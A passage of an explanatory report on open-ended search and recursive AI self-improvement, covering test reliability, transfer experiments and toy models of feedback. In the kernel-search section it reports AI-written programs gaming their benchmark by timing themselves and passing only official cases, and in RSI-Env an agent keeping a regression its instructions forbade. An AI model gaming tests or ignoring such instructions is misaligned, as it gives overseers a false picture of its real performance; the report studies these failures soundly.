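
Zhang and colleagues turned to language models because hand-written formulas for novelty had failed. They cite Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. A search can satisfy a formula with many trivial solutions that differ only superficially. A language model's opinion is harder to satisfy this way, but it is also a measure, with its own weaknesses. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites a finding that language models reviewing scientific papers focus on technical validity and consider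 novelty less than experts do.

*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) describes a rebuilt version of Picbreeder, a website where people had bred images by repeatedly choosing which ones to mutate. In the new version, models that can see replaced the people and chose images by their own taste for thousands of rounds. The human collection looked more varied and more striking to the researchers. People had gone from a face to an eye to a frog to a car, whereas one model reached a car through a car seat, a dashboard and a bonnet ornament.

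Earle and colleagues also measured the images' visual diversity, which was 0.614 for the models' choices and 0.612 for a random baseline. The models did somewhat better at covering common objects, scoring 0.087 against 0.080. Giving the models a thousand different personalities raised visual diversity to 0.665, but it also spread nondescript, noisy pictures that the researchers suspect fooled the models.

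### What an imperfect test lets through

Any filter that makes mistakes faces a problem of proportion. Suppose one variant in 10,000 is useful, and the test passes 90% of useful variants and 1% of useless ones. Out of a million variants, 100 are useful and 90 of those pass. Of the 999,900 useless ones, 9,999 pass. Only 90 of the 10,089 variants that the search keeps, or about 0.9%, are any good. In general, if $p$ is the share of useful variants, $s$ the rate at which they pass and $f$ the rate at which useless ones pass, then

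$$\text{useful share of what is kept}=\frac{ps}{ps+(1-p)f}.$$

The formula doesn't include the number of variants. A search that produces ten million variants at the same rates runs ten times as many tests and keeps 900 useful variants among about 100,000 useless ones, so the useful share is still 0.9%. If the extra variants come from less familiar parts of the search space, where only one in 100,000 is useful, the useful share of those that pass the filter falls to 0.09%.

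Catching every useful variant would raise the useful share of what the search keeps to only 1%. Reducing false passes helps much more. For half of the kept variants to be useful, the test must pass no more than about one in 11,000 useless variants. Adding a second test with the same error rates would leave 81 useful variants and 100 useless ones if its mistakes were independent of the first test's, but it would add almost nothing if both tests passed the same useless variants. Improving the proposals works as well as improving the tests. If one variant in 100 were useful, 48% of the variants that pass the original test would be useful.

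This directly affects accumulation because, at the original rates, a search that breeds from every variant it keeps would spend 99% of its effort on the offspring of useless ones.

### Research ideas before and after the work

Asking an expert to judge a research idea from its proposal takes much less work than testing the idea by doing the research. In an earlier study by Chenglei Si and colleagues, experts rated ideas from a language model as more novel than ideas from human researchers. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) then examined what happened when people carried the ideas out.

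Each of 43 recruited researchers received a randomly assigned idea on a topic of their choice in language processing, without knowing where it came from. Experts had written 19 of the ideas, and an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had generated 24. The researchers could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. They spent 103 hours each on average and wrote a short paper. Another 58 experts reviewed the papers and code blind, scoring them from 1 to 10.

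| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. They also ended up lower on all four, but with only 43 projects, that final difference is not statistically significant. So the study gives good evidence that the proposals made the AI ideas look better than they were, but much weaker evidence that the AI ideas were worse than the human ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is also well behind current models, which may propose better ideas.

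The finding about the test itself should hold for longer. Scores before and after the work were mostly only weakly correlated, and for the AI ideas, excitement before was moderately negatively correlated with excitement after. Even the novelty scores fell, so the reviewers had misjudged novelty as well as quality. Scoring ideas after the work is the better test, but it took about 4,400 hours of work for 43 ideas, which is too much work for any search that produces thousands.

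### Exact tests, and how a search finds their faults

Mathematics has tests that are exact and take little compute. A proof checker accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from the rules. This makes $f$ in the formula above practically zero, so nearly everything the search keeps is valid, however rare valid proofs are among its attempts. New constructions can be just as easy to check. Si and colleagues mention a 2025 system by Novikov and colleagues that found more efficient ways to multiply matrices, and a computer can verify such a method by multiplying out the algebra.

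But a valid proof can be worthless. A proof checker would accept a proof that 2 is greater than 1, then that 3 is greater than 2, and so on forever. Every theorem would be new and correct, but the prover would be no more capable after a million of them. A search for useful mathematics also needs a list of problems that someone wants solved, or a judge of what is interesting, and then the difficulties of judging return.

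Fast code is easier to measure, because a computer can test whether a program gives the right answers and also time it. *CompoundingKernel* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a fixed language model, Claude Opus 5.5, to write kernels, the programs that carry out individual operations on a graphics chip. For each of 235 problems, an archive stores every correct kernel. A controlling agent picks one as a parent and suggests a direction, other agents write new versions, and separate software tests and times them. By November 2026, the benchmark's official site had accepted a kernel as correct for every problem. On the 209 problems in the site's public rankings, the kernels ran on average 4.4 times as fast as the standard code. The search never used the official scores, so they serve as an outside test.

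The archive helped in the way MAP-Elites would suggest. In about a third of the problems, the best kernel descended from one that was more than 10% slower than the best at the time. In one case, a kernel that ran at 9.7 times the standard speed led to a rewrite that ran at only 1.5 times, but the rewrite's descendants eventually reached 27.4 times. The best kernel outside that line reached 24.9 times, so keeping the slow rewrite may have gained only about 10%, although the other lines received far fewer attempts.

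Even here the tests had gaps, and the search found them. An average such as a 1% rate of false passes holds only if variants are generated independently of the test. A search breeds from whatever scores well, so if a variant scores well because of a fault in the test, its offspring can inherit the trait that exploits the fault. Selection also favours variants with inflated scores before any breeding. Suppose a variant's score is its true quality plus an independent error, both follow bell curves, and the errors are spread three times as widely as the quality. The top score among 1,000 variants will average 10.2, of which only 1.0 is quality. Among a million variants, it will average 15.4, of which 1.5 is quality.

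For about the first third of one kernel run, the programs on the winning path chose between versions of themselves by timing them during the test. Qu and colleagues classed this as cheating and banned it. The ban reduced the speed by 6% until the search made up the loss. On another problem, the fastest early kernel passed the official cases but failed on some inputs of other sizes. Repairing it cut the speed-up from 5.7 to 4.2, and its repaired descendants later reached 15.2. The benchmark's makers had rejected 14.5% of the submissions in their own trials for similar tricks. Qu and colleagues also cite a stricter re-examination of another benchmark, in which the best model's speed-up fell from 1.43 to 0.88, making its code slower than the code it was supposed to improve.

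They could add checks whenever they caught a new trick, because rerunning a kernel takes little compute. They still test their kernels instead of proving them correct, because the formal tools they examined cannot model the chip's newest features.

Testing also limited how fast the search could progress. Early in the run, agents queued for chips that were busy only 13% of the time, because each test reserved a chip while its code was still compiling. A restart that fixed this, along with several other things, raised the number of kernels tested per hour 3.6 times. In a separate comparison, the controlling agent beat a simpler rule for choosing parents on 35 of 38 problems given equal time, but on only 15 of 38 given equal attempts. Each version was run only once, so this is at best suggestive evidence that the agent won by getting more kernels tested rather than by choosing better ones.

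Across all 235 problems, the first 2% of the tested kernels delivered 81% of the total improvement in score. The benchmark's score has a fixed maximum, set by the time a perfect kernel would take on that chip. On two of the three public rankings, a perfect kernel would run about 10 times as fast as the standard code, and on the third about 38 times. Once the search reaches that limit, it can keep producing new and correct kernels, but none of them can be faster.

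## Transfer: whether skill at self-made tasks carries over

The kernel search worked on problems that other people had set, so a faster kernel was useful to somebody. An open-ended search usually invents the problems as well as the solutions. Even if it can check every solution perfectly, it may become very good at those problems and no better at anything else. Its capability rises only if solving them improves its results on problems it did not invent.

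### How practice can fail to carry over

Self-made problems may all be variants of one skill, such as proving that 2 is greater than 1, that 3 is greater than 2, and so on. They can also be too easy or too hard to teach anything. A common way to train language models gives the model several attempts at each problem, for example eight, and reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, none is above average and the model learns nothing from that problem. This happens about 92% of the time when the model's success rate on a problem is 99% or 1%, but only about 6% of the time when it is 70%.

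A system may learn a real skill that doesn't help with other tasks. A simulated robot could learn to cross stranger and stranger terrain without getting any better at stacking boxes. The system may also lose old skills as it gains new ones, because a neural network stores everything it has learned in the same weights, and training it on new problems can damage its performance on earlier ones.

A list of solved problems doesn't show any of these failures. It keeps growing even when the problems are repetitive, and it doesn't shrink when the system forgets how to solve the early ones.

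### A test for transfer

A fair test needs held-out tasks, which played no part in the search or training, and a baseline that used the same amount of computing. Let $C(a)$ be an agent's capability, as defined earlier, on the held-out tasks. Start with two identical agents. One goes through the search and becomes $a_{\text{search}}$. The other spends the same compute, $B$, on ordinary training and becomes $a_{\text{base}}$. The advantage of the search per unit of compute is

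$$T=\frac{C(a_{\text{search}})-C(a_{\text{base}})}{B}.$$

Suppose both agents start at 50% and each uses 1,000 hours of computing. The search raises its agent to 58%, while practice on an existing set of problems raises the other to 55%. The search has therefore gained 3 points more per 1,000 hours than the baseline, although without that comparison its gain would be reported as 8. Because $C$ is an average over all the tasks, a loss on one counts against a gain on another. But a loss lowers $C$ only if the test includes the damaged skill, so a system that practises mathematics also needs tests outside mathematics.

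A positive $T$ shows that the search did better than ordinary training, but not that novelty was the reason. Testing that requires a baseline that runs the same search with its preference for novelty switched off. Evidence for unbounded improvement would also require repeated measurements at increasingly large budgets, since a search could gain 8 points in its first 1,000 hours and none in the next 1,000.

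### POET's obstacle courses

POET, which Rui Wang and colleagues introduced in 2019, evolves problems and solutions together. Each problem is a two-dimensional obstacle course with features such as stumps, gaps and rough ground, and each solution is a neural network that controls a two-legged walker. POET keeps a collection of pairs, each with one course and one agent, and repeats four steps:

1. Mutate: copy a course that its agent handles well and change some of its obstacles.
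2. Filter: discard the new course if it is too easy or too hard for the current agents, and prefer courses unlike earlier ones.
3. Train: let each agent practise on its own course for a while.
4. Move: try agents on one another's courses, and replace an agent if a visitor does better.

The last step lets an agent escape a bad habit. In one run, an agent on flat ground had learned to shuffle forward on one knee. A copy moved to a course with stumps, where it had to stand up to make progress. When the copy later returned to flat ground, it beat the kneeling agent. This is a small, easily observed example of transfer, because practice on one problem improved performance on another.

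Wang and colleagues then trained new agents directly on difficult courses that POET had solved, without training them on other courses first, and the new agents got stuck. Hughes and colleagues cite this as an example of stepping stones, because POET's agents eventually solve courses that direct optimisation cannot.

The comparison is good evidence that the detours helped on those courses, but it favours POET because the courses came from the set that POET had already solved. A fairer comparison would also include difficult courses designed by someone else, since direct training might solve some that POET might not.

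A later version of POET, from 2020, came with a measure of progress that counts the new courses the system has created and later solved. A course counts only if it was neither too easy nor too hard for the agents when it appeared. If the count keeps rising, the system has not run out of problems it can learn to solve.

The count does not measure how capable any one agent is. If a system has produced 1,000 such courses and each agent can solve only ten of them, the count is 1,000, but each agent would score 1% when tested on all the courses. The count also does not fall when an agent forgets a course, or depend on whether anyone wanted the courses solved. Hughes and colleagues describe POET's agents as highly capable specialists, and expect POET to plateau once the agents can solve every kind of terrain that its description of a course allows.

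### XLand and AdA

Google DeepMind's XLand, introduced in 2021, has a much larger range of tasks. It is a simulated 3D world where both the landscape and the rules of the game can change. DeepMind tested its agents on games they had not trained on, including versions of hide and seek and capture the flag.

According to Hughes and colleagues, the version used to train AdA in 2023 had 25 billion possible task variants. At one per second, an agent would need almost 800 years to try them all. AdA's training instead prioritizes tasks from which the agent is likely to learn most. As training continues, the agent can handle a wider range of held-out environments that require more complex skills. It solves some on the first attempt and others after a few.

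This is better evidence of transfer than POET's count, because the agent had never practised in the test environments. But those environments were all simulated worlds of the same general kind, so the result does not show that skills from XLand would help with programming or chemistry.

Hughes and colleagues estimate that the novelty of AdA's abilities starts to level off after about a month of training. They think that with ten times as much compute, AdA would almost certainly stop being open-ended for a human observer. They treat successive versions of the agent as the artifacts, and the observer tries to predict what each version can do. Novelty and capability therefore slow down together in this case, unlike in a maze where robots can keep finding new places to stop.

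The researchers attribute the plateau to a limited range of tasks and a limited neural network. In experiments with AdA, a larger agent and a larger number of tasks each helped it handle a wider range of environments. But people supplied the larger agent and the extra tasks, so the result does not show that the search can overcome these limits by itself.

### A language model that writes its own mathematics problems

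Language models can invent problems that are not limited to a list of obstacles. In *OpenSIR* (Kwan, Leang and colleagues, 2025), a single model alternates between writing mathematics problems and solving them. It starts with one problem, "What is 1+1?", and uses no answers from people. The model attempts each new problem several times, and its most common answer becomes the reference answer.

As the writer of a problem $q$, the model receives the reward

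$$R(q)=\alpha\,\text{solvability}(q)+\lambda\,\text{length}(q)+\gamma\,\text{diversity}(q)+\delta\,\text{format}(q),$$

where the Greek letters are fixed weights. Solvability is highest when 70% of the attempts agree with the reference answer, and is zero below 50% or above 90%. Length rewards problems that need longer solutions, and format rewards correct layout. Diversity is the distance from the new problem to the most similar one in the archive, using numerical representations of their meaning. This is almost the same rule that kept the crawling robot in the earlier example of novelty search. Kwan and colleagues call the whole sum a novelty score, but only the diversity term measures difference from earlier problems.

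They tested four models on seven mathematics benchmarks. For comparison, they trained the same models on about 7,500 problems written by people, and with two earlier methods in which models write their own problems. One of these methods, Absolute Zero, checks answers by running Python code. The other, R-Zero, uses separate models to write and solve problems and penalises repetition. The table gives average scores in per cent. For training on human problems, it shows each model's score with the better of two problem sets.

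| Model | Before training | Human problems | Absolute Zero | R-Zero | OpenSIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 25.6 | 28.3 | 26.7 | 27.2 | 29.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 29.9 | 31.8 | 30.8 | 30.5 | 33.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 51.0 | 51.9 | 50.7 | 51.4 | 54.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 73.8 | 74.3 | 71.8 | 71.1 | 76.2 |

Absolute Zero and R-Zero lowered the score in three of their eight runs, so practice on self-made problems can hurt performance. Their creators had reported much larger gains, but they used models without the later stages of training that all four models here had received. Kwan and colleagues also ran both methods themselves, and the creators might have tuned them better.

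OpenSIR also raised the average score on three benchmarks of general reasoning by 2.7 to 4.8 points, although the models had practised only mathematics. Scores improved for all 40 combinations of model and benchmark. But all ten benchmarks test reasoning or academic knowledge, so they would not show the loss of a quite different skill.

In the comparison with human problems, every method trained on a similar number of problems and solutions, but each OpenSIR update used twice as much compute as an ordinary training update. The extra compute probably doesn't explain the whole difference in performance, because the other methods levelled off or declined during training while OpenSIR was still improving.

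Training of this kind might only make a model more consistent at what it could already do. Kwan and colleagues checked this by allowing up to 256 attempts at each problem in five benchmarks. If training had only improved consistency, the original model should have caught up with enough attempts, but it did not.

The problems had also become harder by the end of training. The model being trained still solved about 70% of its own problems, as the reward encouraged. The original, untrained model, used as a fixed reference, solved 48% of the new problems at first, then 58%, and only 32% by the end.

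### Switching the novelty reward off

Kwan and colleagues removed only the diversity reward from the method in a test with the smallest of the four models. They also tested a version that stopped training the model to write problems, and one that rewarded problems with solve rates as low as 10%.

| Version | Mathematics | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.58 | 14.31 |
| Full method | 29.57 | 17.02 |
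| No diversity reward | 26.84 | 14.52 |
| Problem-writer not trained | 25.89 | 14.27 |
| Solve rates down to 10% | 25.97 | not reported |

This comparison separates the effect of novelty from that of extra training, because the version without the diversity reward also practised on its own problems. The diversity reward raised the number of mathematical concepts in the problems from 3,328 to 5,914. It accounts for 2.7 of the 4.0 points gained in mathematics and 2.5 of the 2.7 points gained in general reasoning, so for this model at least, more variety did produce more capability.

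The two versions in the bottom rows limit how far that result extends, because both kept the diversity reward but gained almost nothing. In one, the problem-writer was untrained and could not adjust the difficulty as the solver improved, and the solve rate varied about four times as much as in the full method. The other accepted lower solve rates, which let in harder problems, but many had the wrong reference answer. OpenAI's GPT-5 agreed with the reference answer on 42% of problems from this version, compared with 71% from the full method. In OpenSIR, novelty was valuable when the problems were also solvable, suitably difficult and mostly correct.

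Kwan and colleagues then extended one run of the same model from 200 steps to 500. Its mathematics score rose from 25.6% to 33.5% by step 300 and stayed around 33% until the end. By step 300, the problems had also become less varied in topic and difficulty, even though the diversity reward was still in force. This narrowing may have caused the plateau, but the run can't establish that, because a limit to what so small a model can learn might have caused both.

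Combining human problems with the model's own also worked better than using either alone. When each training step used half of each, the smallest model scored 31.35% in mathematics, compared with 29.57% for OpenSIR alone and 28.27% for human problems alone.

### Eight small models against eight tries

OpenSIR improves one model, while AC/DC, the system in *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (Dai, Meinardus and colleagues, 2026), evolves a population of models and an archive of tasks together. AC/DC makes new models by blending the weights of existing ones and adding small random changes. A larger language model writes the tasks, each with an answer and a program that scores attempts. It makes a task harder or easier depending on how many of the models solve it, or writes a new variant. Filters reject tasks that resemble old ones or that no model can solve. The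 system favours models that solve tasks on which better models fail.

Dai and colleagues ran this for 50 generations and chose eight models that together solved the most self-made tasks. They then tested the eight on standard benchmarks that were not used in the search. Their main measure is coverage, the share of questions that at least one of the models answers correctly.

Coverage increases with the number of tries. If a model has a 30% chance of answering a question and its attempts are independent, eight attempts will include a correct answer 94% of the time. Dai and colleagues therefore compared the eight evolved models with one ordinary model that answered every question eight times, and with the three specialist models that the evolution started from, which gave eight answers in total. The table shows AC/DC's lead or deficit in percentage points.

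| Model family | Against one model, eight answers | Against three specialists, eight answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B | −1.0 | −2.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +0.6 | −0.4 |
| Qwen3 14B | +1.5 | −0.8 |
| DeepSeek V1 7B | +7.0 | +6.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | −4.1 | not reported |

The average advantage over a single model is 2.0 points for the first four families, but most of it comes from DeepSeek, and including Llama 3 reduces it to 0.8. For three of the four families, taking more answers from the original specialists worked better than 50 generations of evolution. Dai and colleagues object that someone had to choose how to divide the eight answers among the specialists, and that AC/DC did better on most of the benchmarks that weren't multiple choice. Still, using the specialists again required no search, because they existed before the search began.

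Three expert reviewers classed 69% of a sample of the self-made tasks as unlike the standard benchmarks, compared with 10% of tasks taken from those benchmarks. But removing the filter that rejects familiar tasks lowered coverage by only 0.4 points with eight Qwen2 models, and by 0.5 with three. Choosing models only for their overall score, instead of also favouring unusual strengths, lowered it by 1.2 points with eight models and 2.5 with three. Variety among the models therefore appears to have mattered more than filtering out familiar tasks.

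Another comparison suggests that changing the tasks helps. With eight Qwen2.5 models, coverage was 67.9% when the tasks kept evolving and 64.3% when they were fixed. But the 64.3% comes from the fifth generation of an AC/DC run, before its tasks first changed, and the 67.9% comes from the end of the evolution, 45 generations later. Dai and colleagues expect that a search with fixed tasks would have improved little after the fifth generation, and another search with fixed tasks did slow down early. Because they did not run the fixed-task search to the end, however, they cannot separate the effect of new tasks from that of the extra generations.

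They also acknowledge that AC/DC mostly recombines skills its starting models already have. An endless supply of new tasks cannot by itself add knowledge that none of those models has, and recombining their skills may eventually stop producing useful mixtures.

### Tasks chosen for their relevance

A system can also choose training tasks for their relevance to known weaknesses instead of their novelty. *The Trinity* (2026) keeps the language model's weights fixed, as TerraLingua did, and improves the harness, the software around the model that manages its prompts, memory, planning and tools. The system first analyses how the agent succeeds and fails on existing benchmarks. It then groups tasks that depend on the same ability, such as tracking a changing environment, and builds simplified worlds for practising it.

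Each world must pass a check by separate software that it works, and it must be neither too easy nor too hard for an agent with a fixed harness. After practice, the evolved harnesses raised the average score by 34 points on 28 benchmarks that had guided the training and by 26 points on 18 that had not, so about three quarters of the improvement carried over. The designers had split the benchmarks into these two groups before the system worked out which abilities to practise.

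*The Trinity* shows that large gains on other tasks can accompany practice in generated worlds, but its method gives little reason to think novelty caused them. The system chose worlds to match abilities that real tasks require. It also selects a suitable harness for each new task, so the 26-point gain reflects that selection as well as the practice.

### Letting an agent choose what to improve

In *RSI-Env*, Qu, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave an agent the most open goal, which is simply to get better. The agent was built on Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight language model, with a very simple harness. It could change the harness, train the model or both, in up to ten three-hour rounds. It had to devise its own tests because it received no benchmark names or scores. In other runs, the researchers told it to improve its reasoning, tool use or knowledge, still without benchmark scores.

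They then tested each result on 198 difficult science questions (GPQA Diamond), 30 competition mathematics problems (AIME 2026), 89 computing tasks (Terminal-Bench 2.1) and 500 short factual questions (SimpleQA). The last column gives the average change across the four benchmarks, weighted equally.

| Goal | GPQA Diamond | AIME 2026 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | SimpleQA | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
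| Starting system | 65.2% | 53.3% | 12.4% | 82.0% | |
| Open | 73.2% | 56.7% | 9.0% | 77.2% | +0.8 |
| Reasoning | 69.2% | 53.3% | 6.7% | 80.0% | −0.9 |
| Use of tools | 70.2% | 70.0% | 14.6% | 80.0% | +5.5 |
| Knowledge | 53.0% | 66.7% | 5.6% | 88.0% | +0.1 |

With the open goal, the agent gained 8 points on science questions but lost almost 5 on factual ones. Its instructions were to avoid such regressions, so either its own tests did not detect the loss or it kept the change anyway. The 3.4-point rise in mathematics is only three more correct answers in 90 attempts, and the fall on Terminal-Bench is three fewer tasks solved. All of the gain came from a new harness, since the agent never changed the model's weights in this run.

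Telling an agent what to improve helped it improve in that area but did not prevent losses in other areas. The agent told to improve its knowledge raised its SimpleQA score to 85% by changing its harness, then to 88% by training the model on 48 examples. By the end of the run, its score on science questions had fallen by 12 points. The agent told to improve its tool use made its largest gain in mathematics.

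In a third group of runs, Qu and colleagues named the benchmark and let the agent see its scores. The agent reached 60.0% on mathematics and 18.0% on Terminal-Bench, both higher than with the corresponding general goal. But its SimpleQA score fell to 65.6%, 16 points below the starting system and 22 below the agent told only to improve its knowledge. With one run for each goal, it is hard to tell how much of these differences comes from the feedback and how much from chance.

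Every run tests transfer in that the agent did not practise on the final questions. None isolates the effect of novelty, because the procedure did not reward the agent for trying something different. The starting system also had no comparable period of ordinary tuning. Qu and colleagues did have stronger outside models improve the agent under the open goal, but these models used much less of the available time. The agent spent 29 hours improving itself. GPT-6 Astra spent 7 hours and achieved an average gain of 2.2 points, while GPT-5.6 Sol stopped after little more than an hour and left the agent worse on all four benchmarks.

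## Feedback: when gains improve the search itself

An agent that carries its skills over to new tasks has become more capable, but it won't necessarily improve faster as a result. In the kernel search, the programs for graphics chips became several times faster while the language model that wrote them stayed the same. Gains speed up progress only if they change the search itself, so that the improved agent proposes better variants than its predecessor did, tests them faster or more accurately, or combines old ones more skilfully.

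If improvements become harder to find as a system gets better, as the broader form of the complexity brake predicts, progress accelerates only when feedback speeds up the search more than the extra difficulty slows it down.

### A model of feedback against difficulty

The following toy model is original to this report. Let $C$ be capability on a scale with no upper limit, starting at 0. Suppose useful variants thin out as $e^{-C}$, so each extra unit of capability makes the next improvement about 2.7 times as rare. Suppose also that capability speeds up the search by a factor of $e^{aC}$, where $a$ is the strength of the feedback. If $k$ is the rate of progress at the start, then

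$$\frac{dC}{dt}=k\,e^{-C}\,e^{aC}=k\,e^{(a-1)C}.$$

For $a=1$ the solution is $C=kt$. For any other value of $a$ it is

$$C(t)=\frac{\ln\bigl(1+(1-a)kt\bigr)}{1-a}.$$

The table shows how long the search takes to reach two levels of capability when $k$ is 1 per month.

| Feedback | Time to reach $C=5$ | Time to reach $C=10$ |
|---|---|---|
| $a=0$ | 147 months | 22,025 months |
| $a=0.5$ | 22 months | 295 months |
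| $a=1$ | 5 months | 10 months |
| $a=1.5$ | 1.84 months | 1.99 months |

Without feedback, capability keeps growing, but only as the logarithm of time, so each unit takes 2.7 times as long as the one before. With feedback of $a=0.5$, growth is much faster but still logarithmic. Each unit of capability makes the search 1.6 times as fast but makes improvements 2.7 times as rare, so progress keeps slowing. At $a=1$ the two effects cancel and capability grows at a constant rate. Above 1, capability becomes infinite at time $1/((a-1)k)$, which is two months when $a=1.5$.

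Doubling $k$, perhaps by running twice as many computers, halves every time listed in the table. It does not change the kind of growth, which depends only on $a$.

A ceiling on useful variants stops growth in every case. If nothing better than $C=10$ exists, a search with feedback of 1.5 stops there after just under two months, and a search with no feedback stops there after more than 1,800 years.

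### What the exponential assumptions decide

The sharp threshold at $a=1$ exists because the model gives difficulty and feedback the same mathematical form, so whichever is stronger at the start stays stronger. If useful variants thinned out as $e^{-C^2}$ instead, difficulty would eventually outweigh feedback for any $a$. With $a=4$, progress would speed up until $C=2$, slow to its original rate by $C=4$ and keep slowing. If variants thinned out only as $1/(1+C)^2$, feedback would eventually outweigh difficulty for any positive $a$, and capability would become infinite. Nobody knows which form, if any, describes the search for better AI.

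Whether growth appears to accelerate also depends on the scale. If we define $D=e^C$, the same model becomes $dD/dt=kD^a$. With no feedback ($a=0$), $C$ grows logarithmically while $D$ grows linearly. With $a=0.5$, $C$ still grows logarithmically, but $D$ grows quadratically and so appears to accelerate. Only the divergence at $a>1$ occurs on both scales, and at the same time.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, analyses a more general model of AI research. Its deciding quantity is

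$$\mathcal R_{AI}=\frac{\chi a}{\sigma}.$$

Here $a$ is again the strength of feedback, $\sigma$ is the rate at which research gets harder, and $\chi$ is the fraction of potential feedback that remains after evaluating and building the next system. If $\mathcal R_{AI}$ exceeds 1, a small improvement leads to larger ones in later generations, and below 1 its effect dies away. The toy model is the special case in which $\sigma$ and $\chi$ both equal 1. If slow reviews or failed tests reduced $\chi$ to 0.6, a feedback strength of 1.5 would give an $\mathcal R_{AI}$ of 0.9, which is too little for amplification.

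Burtsev also includes a delay, because a better model must be trained and tested before it can help with research. When research is very fast, this delay limits growth, and the effect of an improvement multiplies by about $\mathcal R_{AI}$ in each development cycle. With $\mathcal R_{AI}=1.5$ and a six-month cycle, the effect takes about ten months to double, however much computing the developer buys. Adding any fixed delay to the toy model also removes the infinity, because during each cycle the search can use only the finite capability it had one cycle earlier and so can make only finite progress.

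Amplification can also end by itself. In one version of Burtsev's model, research becomes harder as capability $x$ approaches a limit $X$, with $\sigma=\beta/(X-x)$. If $X=1$, $\beta=2$ and the realised feedback stays at 6, then $\mathcal R_{AI}$ starts at 3 and falls to 1 when $x$ reaches $2/3$. Burtsev does not treat $X$ as a final ceiling on AI, because a scientific breakthrough might raise it.

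### Sixty thousand generations of bacteria

In Lenski's experiment with *E. coli*, fitness gains have slowed but show no sign of stopping. He started twelve populations from one ancestral strain in 1988. Every day researchers move 1% of each population into a fresh flask, where it grows for about 6.6 generations. They measure fitness as the growth rate of evolved bacteria relative to that of a competing reference strain.

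Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski (2013), in *Long-Term Dynamics of Adaptation in Asexual Populations*, compared two curves with the first 50,000 generations. Both slow down over time, but one has a ceiling at about 1.70 times the ancestor's fitness and the other has none. The curve without a ceiling fitted much better. It is the power law

$$w=(0.00515\,t+1)^{0.0950},$$

where $w$ is average fitness relative to the ancestor and $t$ is the number of generations.

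Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015) then tested both curves on new data in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*. They ran more than 1,100 competitions with nine of the populations, leaving out three that the standard method could no longer measure. Between generations 40,000 and 60,000, fitness rose by 5.1%. The power law, which has no ceiling, had predicted 3.9%, and the curve with a ceiling had predicted 1.3%. The difference between the observed gain and the power law's prediction was only marginally significant.

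The power law has no upper limit, but it grows extremely slowly. If it continued to hold, the bacteria would reach twice their ancestor's fitness after about 286,000 generations, or 120 years, and three times their ancestor's fitness after about 20 million generations, or 8,500 years. No experiment of finite length can rule out a ceiling at some higher fitness.

The toy model with no feedback exactly matches the fitted curve if $C$ is the logarithm of fitness divided by 0.095 and $k$ is 0.00515 per generation. A model with feedback of 0.5 would also match it under a different conversion from fitness to $C$, so the curve alone cannot show whether feedback is absent or weak. Biologists have similar trouble explaining the slowdown. Wiser and colleagues attributed it to competition between lineages with different useful mutations, and to mutations that help less when the bacteria carrying them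 are already fit. But *The impact of macroscopic epistasis on long-term evolutionary dynamics* (2014) found that a slowing fitness curve alone does little to distinguish between explanations, including some in which mutations do not affect one another at all.

Several populations did evolve a much higher mutation rate, which changed the search itself, and they improved faster than the others. In the toy model, a single jump like this raises $k$. $a$ would rise only if fitter bacteria kept evolving still better ways to produce useful mutations.

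### An agent that can edit its own improver

Software agents can change their search more directly than bacteria can. The Darwin Gödel Machine relied on the overlap between the skills needed for coding tasks and for self-modification, but its agents could not change every part of the process. People wrote the fixed procedure for examining the results and assigning each agent something to improve.

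*Hyperagents* removes the fixed procedure. Each hyperagent is one editable program with two parts, a task agent that does the work and a meta agent that can rewrite both the task agent and itself. The language model behind both parts stays fixed.

The researchers ran the system on two tasks together. One was to predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper, and the other was to write reward functions that train a simulated four-legged robot. The scores below are medians over five runs on held-out tasks.

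| Version | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 0.00 | 0.060 |
| Full system | 0.71 | 0.372 |
| Meta agent fixed | 0.00 | 0.213 |
| No archive | 0.00 | 0.116 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.59 | 0.348 |

The full system did significantly better than the versions without an editable meta agent or an archive. It did not do significantly better than the older system once people had rewritten that system's fixed procedure for these tasks, so its main advantage was that it needed no manual rewriting. The initial score of zero in paper review exaggerates the improvement, because the first agent failed by not giving its answers in the required format, and part of the rise came from learning that format.

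The researchers tested whether skill at improving agents carries over to a new subject by moving evolved hyperagents to the task of grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. They froze each meta agent and gave it 50 attempts to produce a better task agent. The original meta agent achieved a median gain of 0.0, and the evolved ones 0.63. Moving only the evolved meta agent gave 0.62, while moving only the evolved task agent gave 0.10. The skill therefore transferred, and almost all of it was in the meta agent. Evolved hyperagents had, for example, built tools to track performance across generations and a memory of what had worked and why.

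This result counts as feedback because earlier gains made later search more productive. Acceleration would require the effect to build up over many rounds, and the evidence for that is much weaker. After 200 rounds in which meta agents could keep changing, those that started from evolved hyperagents reached 0.64 on mathematics grading and those that started from scratch reached 0.61, a difference that was not significant. Starting from evolved hyperagents helped early on, but the search from scratch had almost caught up by the end.

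The researchers say they have not shown self-accelerating improvement. The tasks, the language model, the evaluation and, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing parents all stayed fixed. Researchers could test for acceleration directly by freezing meta agents from several points in one long run and comparing how much improvement each produces in 50 attempts. For improvement to accelerate, feedback would have to keep increasing those gains even as the task got harder.

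### Improvement without scores

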